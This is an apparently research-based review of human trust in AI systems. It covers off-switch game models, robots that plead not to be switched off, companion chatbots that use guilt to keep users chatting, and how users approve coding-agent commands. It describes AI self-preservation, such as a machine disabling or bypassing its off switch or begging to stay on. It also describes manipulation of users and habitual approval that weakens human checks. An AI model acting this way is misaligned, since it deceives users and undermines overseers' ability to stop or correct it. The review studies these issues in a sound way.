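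The exception may be due to perceived autonomy rather than feelings. In the experiment where sentience raised perceived harm, the description didn't mention autonomy, and participants who read that Corion had feelings also assumed it was much more autonomous. When Pauketat and colleagues specified both qualities separately, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. They suggest that people who hear about a sentient AI may imagine an independent one, and that its independence worries them.

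The descriptions didn't portray Corion as hostile. At its most independent, it read about the weather. People seem to regard a machine that sets its own goals as slightly more dangerous even when those goals are harmless, perhaps because the goals could change. But the questions were about AI in general, and participants never had to decide whether to use Corion. Autonomy also had no effect on support for banning advanced AI. A small increase in worry about AI may make little difference to whether someone accepts an assistant that saves them an hour a day.

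Both descriptions also made people more inclined to say that AI deserves fair treatment. Believing that a machine can feel might therefore discourage people from exploiting it, as Karpus and colleagues suspect, without making them think it has good intentions toward them.

### The machine or its maker

A belief that a system means well may be about the machine or the people behind it, as Lee and See's account implies. Most of the experiments above focus on the machine. Pataranutaporn and colleagues described the chatbot's own motives, and Cominelli and colleagues told participants that the robot made its own decisions.

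The clearest evidence that the people behind a machine affect how others treat it comes from games played for money. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its winnings determined what another person would earn. In their own trust game and prisoner's dilemma, no human benefited from the AI's points, but they suggest that Japanese players may have been more likely than Americans to imagine that someone did. If so, some of the apparent difference in how people in the two countries treat machines comes from whether they think a person benefits.

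Thinking about the people behind a machine can also make users trust it less. A player may be kinder to a computer if its winnings go to a stranger, but a customer may be more suspicious of a shopping assistant once she remembers who earns the commission. The effect should depend on whose interests users think the system serves and whether those interests conflict with their own.

Whether a user trusts the company or the chatbot itself also matters when circumstances change. Suppose a new owner takes over a mental health chatbot and begins to sell advertising. A user who trusted the company's goodwill has a reason to reconsider on the day of the sale, but one who believed the chatbot cared about her may notice nothing until its answers change, or even then if they change gradually. A company that encourages users to see the chatbot as a friend may therefore keep their trust for longer than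 its conduct deserves.

An experiment could separate the two beliefs by giving everyone the same chatbot and independently varying how it and its owner are described. The chatbot would be presented as either warm or a plain tool, and its owner as either a charity or a firm that earns a commission on the treatments it recommends. The researchers would also tell everyone how accurate the chatbot had been, so that participants wouldn't infer its accuracy from its apparent motives. They would then count how many people followed a recommendation that was profitable for the owner. If people judge goodwill by the owner, the commission should make them less likely to follow the recommendation however warm the chatbot seems, whereas if warmth cancels that effect, they are judging the chatbot itself.

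## Switching a system off

A customer who concludes that a shopping assistant works for its owner rather than for her can ignore its next recommendation or switch it off. If she switches it off, she also loses any good it would have done later. A machine with a goal may also have a reason to stay on, which is a further problem for designers. A robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so disabling its own off switch would help it finish the job, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

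*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason not to disable its off switch. This depends partly on how well the machine expects the person to choose, so the paper's model can express the machine's trust in its user as a single number.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering one action. Its only aim is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is unsure what she wants. It moves first and has three options:

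- act at once, so that she has no chance to stop it
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell her what it proposes and wait, so that she can let it act or switch it off

There is only one action, so overriding the robot and switching it off come to the same thing here.

Suppose the robot is tidying a study and finds a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner if she has finished with them and -10 if she hasn't. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she has. If it throws them out without asking, the expected value is:

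0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she approves in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 - 10e

The robot should wait rather than act at once when e is below 0.4. If she is wrong one time in five (e = 0.2), waiting is worth 4 and the robot should ask her. If she decides by tossing a coin (e = 0.5), waiting is worth only 1 and the robot should go ahead without her.

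The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to throw the papers out. When the stakes are equal, a robot that is inclined to act should wait for anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone. If it were 95% sure that it should throw the papers out, it would wait only for someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

The robot's trust in the owner is therefore 1 - e, the probability that she will choose correctly. This probability covers both beliefs in the Delft model, because an owner who sees the mistake but won't press the switch errs just as much as one who doesn't see it. But her willingness can't make up for poor judgement here, whereas it can in the Delft model, where the robot adds the two beliefs together.

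Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or stopping, whatever the robot believes about the action, because she approves only good actions and stops only bad ones. The robot gains from waiting only if it is unsure whether the action is good. If it were certain that the papers should go, it would expect no benefit from asking, only the risk that she might refuse by mistake.

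Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm with a different model that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Their robot learns a person's tastes, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto, from choices that may include mistakes.

This means deference isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has quite good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

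The example with the papers uses a fixed error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less when more is at stake. If an action is worth U to the person, the probability that she lets it go ahead is:

1 / (1 + exp(-U/β))

β measures how unreliable she is. With β at 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the stakes are 10, but 45% of the time when they are 1. Assuming that she errs less when more is at stake seems fair for a box of papers, but may be too optimistic for unfamiliar decisions. A patient might choose a hospital meal more reliably than a course of chemotherapy, even though the chemotherapy matters more.

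People may also err more in one direction than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this with a more general formula. If the owner stops good actions with probability f and approves bad ones with probability g, waiting is worth:

6 - 6f - 4g

If the owner approves everything, waiting for her decision is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and her off switch does no good. Waiting is worth 0 if she refuses everything, so a robot that expected this would have a reason to bypass her.

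All these figures assume that asking the owner doesn't reduce the payoff. If each question reduced it by 1 because of her lost time and annoyance, waiting would be worth 5 - 10e, and the robot should ask only if she erred less than 30% of the time.

### A person who can judge only the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows what the action is worth to her. That is reasonable when the action concerns her own papers, but often not when a medical program chooses a dose or a trading program chooses its next purchase. In those cases, she may have no way to judge the action and only a general opinion of the system.

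Suppose an investor believes that a trading program is acting well with probability q. As before, a good action is worth +10 and a bad one -10. Leaving the program on is then worth:

10q - 10(1 - q) = 20q - 10

This is above 0 only when q is above 0.5, so she switches the program off when she thinks it is less than 50% likely to be acting well. If a bad trade would cost her 90 instead of 10, she should leave it on only when q is above 0.9. Two investors who trust a program equally can therefore make opposite decisions if one has more to lose.

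Beliefs about both ability and goodwill affect q. An investor may think a program predicts prices very well but steers customers towards shares that earn its owner a commission. Her q is then low, because "acting well" means acting well for her.

An off switch is much less useful when the person holding it judges only the system and not each action. Suppose the program is right 60% of the time and the investor knows this. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, so she leaves the program on every time, and the result is worth 2 on average. If she could judge each trade, it would be worth 6. If a scandal then lowered her q to 0.4, she would switch the program off every time, including the 60% of the time it was right. In both cases, her choice carries no information about the particular trade. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a person's choice is unrelated to the action's value, waiting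 for that choice is never better for the system than picking the better of acting and stopping.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

Sometimes a person and a machine each have information that the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an example about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

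| | Legacy code, for version 1.0 | Modern code, for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | -1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth -1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. Always asking is worth 1 on average over both versions.

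The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking the human and asks her only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth +3 or -1, depending on the version. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and agrees on version 2.0, for a payoff of +5. The average over the four combinations is (3 - 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore serves her best by bypassing her half of the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

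Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. This suggests that the assistant could fix the problem by telling her what kind of code it has. She would then know everything, and if it always asked her, the average would rise to 2.

But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person only some of the missing information, or only a limited channel for messages, can make the best policy involve less asking. The expected result never gets worse. Part of the reason for the reduced asking is that the person also learns from whether the assistant asks. In the file example, a question is informative only because the assistant doesn't ask about legacy code.

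When an assistant acts without asking, its user can't tell from this whether it is serving her well. It may know something she doesn't, or it may have a goal she would reject. Garber and colleagues assume that the user and the assistant have the same goal, which a worried user doubts. She might sensibly prefer an assistant that always asks, giving up 0.75 in the file example so that she can stop it.

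### Robots that ask to stay on

In these models, people switch a machine off because of what they expect it to do next. Experiments with robots suggest that people also respond to how the machine treats them. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, alongside a cat-like robot called iCat for eight minutes. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable (it kindly asked whether it could make a suggestion) or disagreeable (it insisted that it was its turn).

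Participants had read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the instruction to do so came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg them not to. They switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech as it turned. Bartneck and colleagues measured the time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

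| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent robot | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Intelligent robot | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

People took about three times as long to switch off the agreeable, intelligent robot as the disagreeable, unintelligent one. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, so its character affected only how long they took. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results because each group had only 8 to 11 people. Times varied so much among the eight people who met the agreeable, intelligent robot that a rough 95% range for their average is 15 to 54 seconds.

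Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people saw the agreeable, intelligent robot as more alive. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all the delay came before people touched it or while they turned it back and forth. But part of the delay may have been politeness, since the robot was already begging during the timed period and people may be more willing to let a pleasant partner finish speaking.

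Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, avoided this problem by starting to time only after the robot had finished objecting. They also included a robot that didn't object. Their 85 participants planned a week of activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then answered its questions about their preferences. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, and was polite but machine-like with the others.

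A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot objected, saying it was scared it would "not brighten up again". Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the robot had been sociable or machine-like beforehand did not significantly affect the decision.

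Surprisingly, people who switched the robot off waited longest when a machine-like robot objected, 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when a sociable one objected. Without an objection, both averages were around 5 seconds. How much people liked the robot didn't explain how long they waited, but people who liked it more reported more stress afterwards.

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea surprised people most when nothing in the robot's earlier behaviour had prepared them for it, so they needed time to make sense of it. If so, people may pause for a long time out of puzzlement as well as affection, and the 34.5-second pause Bartneck reported can't by itself show that people cared about iCat.

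### An explicit instruction to switch it off

People told they could switch Nao off "if they liked" may not have known what the experimenter wanted. When Horstmann and colleagues asked them to rate the sentence from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely. Three of the 14 people who left the robot on said they did so because they had the choice. Participants also heard that their data was still being saved, and two of the 14 were afraid of doing something wrong.

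In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead gave 106 Hungarian students a clear instruction before the task to turn Nao off when they had finished. As each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. A third of the students (35 of 106) did as the robot asked.

The 35 counted as leaving the robot on include students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, then assured them that switching Nao off was safe and wouldn't harm it, and they switched it off. Some of them may have been checking whether the instruction still applied, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that a robot can overrule a human instruction. The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, so it can't show how many would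 have asked for help anyway.

The experiment mainly tested how far the robot's influence depends on interdependence, meaning how much each partner's progress depends on the other. In one group, the student and the robot guided each other across boards of landscape tiles as equals. In another, only the student guided the robot. In the third, they just talked about a route. Őrsi and colleagues expected more students to give in to a robot that had been their equal, but the shares who gave in were similar, at 34%, 29% and 36%.

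The students' role did affect how quickly they decided. Those who had supervised the robot refused its request faster than students in the other groups and took longer to accept it. Őrsi and colleagues think the supervisors found it harder to accept that the robot could control them. The groups, of about 35 students each, were too small to rule out a modest effect of role on the decision itself.

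Students who felt more tension after the robot's request, or more discomfort with the robot, were more likely to leave it on. This doesn't look much like trust, which should make people feel at ease. Őrsi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these students were too shocked to act or were obeying a robot that seemed frightened. The students rated their tension afterwards, so some of it may have come from disobeying the experimenter.

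### A robotic arm that seems to die

People can feel uneasy about switching off a robot even if it doesn't speak. In an experiment by Oberlender and Erel (*It was Tragic*, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were interested in their work. The researcher then asked them to turn the arm off so that it wouldn't overheat. For half the students, all the motors stopped at once, as a robot's motors usually do, while for the others the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

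Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the abrupt stop described it negatively, many saying that the arm had died or was dying. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the arm fold up described this neutrally, for instance as going to sleep. Oberlender and Erel warn that students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That could have exaggerated the contrast, but each student saw only one kind of shutdown, so they couldn't easily have guessed what it was being compared with.

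The study complicates Bartneck's idea that people hesitate because a robot seems alive. Students rated the arm that folded up as more alive than the one that stopped abruptly (3.1 against 2.7 on a five-point scale), but its shutdown upset them less. Their reaction seems to depend on whether switching off looks harmful. People who believe that a robot will wake up again have less reason to hesitate, even if it seems alive.

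Oberlender and Erel didn't measure whether people were willing to turn the arm off, and students saw how it moved only after they had pressed the switch. A gentle shutdown might make people more willing to use the switch next time. That would be useful in a factory, where a worker who dislikes making a robot "die" might wait too long before stopping it.

### Trust, sympathy, politeness or confusion

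In the off-switch game, someone who leaves the robot on expects its next action to be good for her. The people who spared a robot in these experiments had no such reason, because the task was over and nothing that mattered to them depended on what it did next. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about trust. The case of Bartneck's intelligent robot comes closest to a test of trust, since people may have been reluctant to erase a partner that had proved useful, but they all erased it.

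Sympathy has better support. Of the 14 people who left Nao on in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. The second motive is closer to politeness than to sympathy, because people often do as someone asks without feeling sorry for them. It also requires them to see the robot as having a will, which Horstmann and colleagues think the robot's objection encouraged. But people gave these reasons afterwards, and they may have found it easier to say they felt sorry for the robot than to admit they didn't know what the experimenters wanted.

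Confusion probably accounts for some of the hesitation in every experiment with a talking robot, because the plea was unexpected and contradicted what the experimenter had just said or allowed. But confusion can't easily explain all of it. People in both of Horstmann's groups heard the same ambiguous sentence from the experimenter, and almost everyone switched off the robot that stayed silent. The plea must have given people either a motive to spare the robot or a new doubt about what the experiment was for.

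An experimenter could separate trust from sympathy by varying what the robot says. It would tell some participants that it is afraid of the dark, and others that it hasn't finished saving their work. Within each group, some would have seen that the robot is usually right about such things, and others that it is often wrong. If people are judging the robot's reliability, its record should affect how they respond to the warning about their work but not to its plea about the dark.

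The two messages also have opposite effects in the off-switch game. A true warning about unsaved work helps the person choose correctly, while a plea gives her no information about the value of the action and may stop her from using the switch when she should. In the example with the papers, if pleading made the owner allow 30% of the bad actions when she would otherwise have stopped them all, the value of waiting would fall from 6 to 4.8. A robot that aimed only to benefit her would therefore have no reason to plead.

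### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Some chatbots try to change a user's mind when she decides to end a conversation. Ending it stops only her own use, and the service keeps running for everyone else. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. It first reports that people said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of past conversations with three chatbots, and that the share could exceed half in very long conversations. Since people can close an app without saying goodbye, doing so is a sign of politeness.

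De Freitas and colleagues then tested six companion apps, using a language model to play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotional appeal, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss.

They then tested these replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. After people said goodbye, the replies increased their activity by up to 14 times. In statistical tests, the increase was explained by curiosity and by anger at being pressured, not by enjoyment. Some people apparently stayed to find out what the chatbot was hinting at, and others stayed to argue with it.

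This is fairly direct evidence that people can keep a system going while thinking worse of it. In the last experiment, the same appeals made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive wording did the most harm. A company that measured only conversation length would count the appeals as a success. But participants were talking to a chatbot in a study, and someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might respond with guilt or affection instead.

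### When a company retires a chatbot

Users don't always decide when a system is switched off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on the social network X that used the hashtag of the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

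About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or for objecting to changes to it. Wu used another OpenAI model to sort the reasons, with up to two for each post. These were the most common:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
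| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |

The top category covers emotional support, a sense of safety and grief at losing a relationship as well as trust, so it is not clear evidence that people resist losing a system because they trust it. It could include someone who missed the model's company but never took its advice. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, which wrote nearly ten each on average, and people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use the hashtag. The figures therefore describe the campaign's arguments rather than the views of ChatGPT users in general.

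Posts quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) show how strong the attachment could be. One user wrote of being in "full grief mode" and regretted not getting to say goodbye. The posts use some of the same language as the students who watched the robotic arm collapse. Wu also describes an earlier study by Banks of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users understood the loss as a deletion, others as a death.

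These users often distinguished clearly between the chatbot and OpenAI. One called the removal of GPT-4o cruel and warned "Sam", presumably OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that it was a great way to lose their trust forever. The most common theme in Wu's collection was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could still trust the company. Affection for a chatbot can evidently turn users against the company that takes it away.

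## Overriding advice and adopting a system

Most people who disagree with a system's suggestion reject it and keep using the system. A shop planner whose software forecasts sales of 400 umbrellas may type in 600 because she has seen the weather report, then accept the next thirty forecasts unchanged. Companies can easily log overrides, but the override rate is not a reliable measure of trust, because people override systems they trust and accept output from systems they don't. The option to override also affects whether people adopt a system at all.

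### Why people override

The planner overrides a forecast because she has information that the software lacks. She can doubt that one forecast without having an opinion about the software's other forecasts. Such overrides can improve forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites case studies in which managers spotted poor statistical forecasts and corrected them.

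People also override a system because of its past mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even when they had watched it outperform the human. This may be partly because people expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that algorithms learn from their errors.

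False alarms do similar damage. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but in 19 of every 20 warnings the combination is safe for the patient. A doctor who dismissed every warning would be right 95% of the time. If each warning takes 30 seconds to read, she would have to read for ten minutes, on average, to find one that matters. Her override rate would look like stubbornness, but false alarms would be the main cause.

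The time and effort needed to check an output can raise or lower the override rate, depending on which response is quickest. A doctor with no time to read a warning dismisses it without forming a view of it, and this counts as an override. For a programmer with no time to read a command, the quickest response is to approve it, also without forming a view, and this counts as acceptance.

People also override to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast using their own information and an algorithm's signal. Skilled workers know more than the algorithm and should sometimes overrule it, while unskilled workers know less and should always follow it. Overruling the algorithm is therefore a sign of skill, so unskilled workers reject good advice to look skilled, even though they may trust the algorithm completely. Responsibility can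 also give people a reason to follow advice they doubt, for example if a hospital blames doctors more for a failed override than for following bad advice.

Suspicion of a system's purpose is the driver with the least evidence behind it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* lists five causes of algorithm aversion from a review by Burton and colleagues: false expectations, a lack of perceived control, a mismatch between how people and algorithms reason, a lack of incentives, and different ideas of what makes a decision rational. None of them is about motives. That may be because people have little reason to suspect a motive behind a sales forecast or a test-score prediction, but good reason to suspect one behind a shopping assistant that earns commission.

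### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. It used to ask permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the agent's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

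Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users. A "turn" here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

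Taken alone, the first row would suggest that trust grows with experience, and the second that it shrinks. Anthropic argues that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can object before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who disliked the agent had probably left before they became experienced, and those who stayed may give it harder tasks. It is also unclear from the second row how much more closely experienced users supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same finding and says that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

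Few interruptions seem to be judgments of the agent. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, including information the user had forgotten to give. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). None of the listed reasons concerns whether the agent or Anthropic has good intentions. But the list covers only about two thirds of interruptions, and Claude classified them.

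### What a low override rate means

A 97% approval rate for an AI system's commands could mean that 97% of them were fine or that hardly anyone read them. Suppose 3 commands in every 100 are dangerous. A programmer who reads them all and rejects those 3 has the same 3% override rate as one who rejects 3 at random, but the second programmer has probably approved every dangerous command.

An experimenter can test whether people approve requests out of habit by planting an error. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence that a large part of the 97% reflects habit.

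The testers may have been more careless than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a program checks each action. That program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

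The testers rejected only 6 commands that the program had allowed, so having both the testers and the program check every command would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. But the comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that each would have stopped.

Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and in how careful they were.

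People can miss an AI system's error even when they are paying attention. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. Someone whose own opinion has moved towards the wrong answer sees no reason to override it, and may approve it sincerely after reading everything carefully.

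People can also check forecasts and still intervene in the wrong places. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants could adjust forecasts that came from an algorithm or another person. They were less likely to change a forecast when its error was large than when it was small, and their changes to the worst forecasts also tended to be smaller. They received no feedback and had only a short profile to judge from, so the worst forecasts may not have looked wrong.

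The 39% rejection rate for plans is just as ambiguous. It suggests that people do scrutinise an agent's work when they have a real choice to make. Yet a plan is partly a matter of taste, and a user may reject a perfectly good one because reading it has shown her what she wants. Without knowing how many plans were bad, nobody can say whether 39% is too high or too low. (Measures of appropriate reliance supply this missing information by comparing each decision with the right answer.)

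### When checking pays

Approving commands without reading them can be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy ten hours of work. A programmer who reads every command and catches every dangerous one saves an average of 36 seconds per command, so reading is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If she catches only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, she saves about 5 seconds per command. If she catches 5%, she saves less than 2 seconds and might do better not to read them.

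In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model the choice to adopt an AI system as a game between users and developers. A developer makes either a safe system or an unsafe one. Over several rounds, the user decides whether to use it and whether to pay to check what the developer has done. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, which is a behaviour and so closer to what Lee and See would call reliance.

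In their main example, using a safe system is worth 4 per round, using an unsafe one costs 0.8, and the game lasts ten rounds. A user who always checks uses an unsafe system once, finds out and stops. She avoids a loss of 0.8 in nine rounds out of ten, or 0.72 per round. Checking every round is therefore better than never checking when:

cost of a check < share of developers who are unsafe × 0.72

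She should pay up to 0.36 for a check if half of developers are unsafe, but only up to 0.072 if one in ten is.

The model also includes a user who checks until the system has been safe three times running and then checks only a quarter of the time. If a check costs 0.1, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | Half of developers unsafe | One in ten unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 1.60 | 3.52 |
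| Always check | 1.86 | 3.49 |
| Check until satisfied, then occasionally | 1.89 | 3.54 |

Constant checking is worse than none when most developers are safe, but occasional checking is best in both columns. The gains are small because the harm in this example is small. If the harm to the user from an unsafe system were 8 instead of 0.8, constant checking would be well worth doing even if only one developer in ten were unsafe.

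These figures assume a fixed share of unsafe developers, but developers respond to what users do. In the example, developers earn 4 per round from each user, safety costs them 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system might be 0.1. If nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. If everybody checks, the unsafe developer loses its users after one round and averages 0.39 per round. Users who check therefore protect those who don't, so each user has an incentive to leave the checking to others.

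Bashir and colleagues simulated users and developers who copy whatever has worked for others. With this weak penalty and a low cost of checking, developers quickly began building safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles, because users checked less once systems were safe and developers then cut back on safety. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers stopped making systems safe, and users eventually abandoned the technology. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers building safe systems even when users never check.

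In the model, a check always reveals the truth, but the experiment with the planted command shows that this can be far from reality. Pressing an approval button without reading takes some of the effort of checking but puts little pressure on companies to be honest. Regulators who want users to provide that pressure would have to make checks easy and informative, for instance by publishing audits that an ordinary customer can understand.

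### Letting people adjust an algorithm

The option to override an algorithm also matters when people decide whether to adopt it. People often decline to adopt algorithms that would help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people reject algorithms because they can't tolerate errors they know will happen, and that a chance to correct some of those errors would make people more willing to use the algorithms.

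In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. Accurate predictions earned up to $5. Before starting, most participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average. If they chose the model, some could not change its forecasts, and others could change them within limits. A second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

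| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose it, first experiment | Chose it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 points | not tested | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 points | not tested | 68% |

The size of the permitted change made almost no difference to whether participants chose to use the model. An adjustment of 2 points does little to correct a model that is off by 17.5, and participants' bonus changed by only 10 cents for every 5 points of average error, so they can't have been basing their choice on how much money the adjustments would earn them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't much mind how little they get.

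Participants didn't use all the control they had. Those who could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 points changed them by 5.0 on average, and those who could change them by up to 2 changed them by 1.3. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts made participants more likely to use the model, and few strayed far from it, so the groups that could adjust made more accurate forecasts and earned more.

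More trust in the model doesn't explain these choices. In both experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the model and how accurate they thought it was. The groups' answers showed no notable differences, even though adoption more than doubled in the first experiment.

Opinions did change in a third experiment, in which people made ten forecasts using an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again. The attitude seems to have followed the behaviour, whereas in most accounts of trust and reliance the attitude comes first.

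The experiments give no evidence that people adopt a system they can correct because they feel trusted by it, rather than because they simply want control, though feeling trusted may play a part. The experiments measured accuracy, confidence and satisfaction, and the model gave no sign of judging anybody. A supplementary study also found that people preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the effect isn't limited to machines.

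### Replications and a trade-off

The main effect has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model. Of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. This 23-point gap is almost the same as in the second original experiment.

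Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the weather, the time and other facts. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the graphs could be between a fall of 11 percentage points and a rise of 18, so transparency might still matter. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may have paid them little attention.

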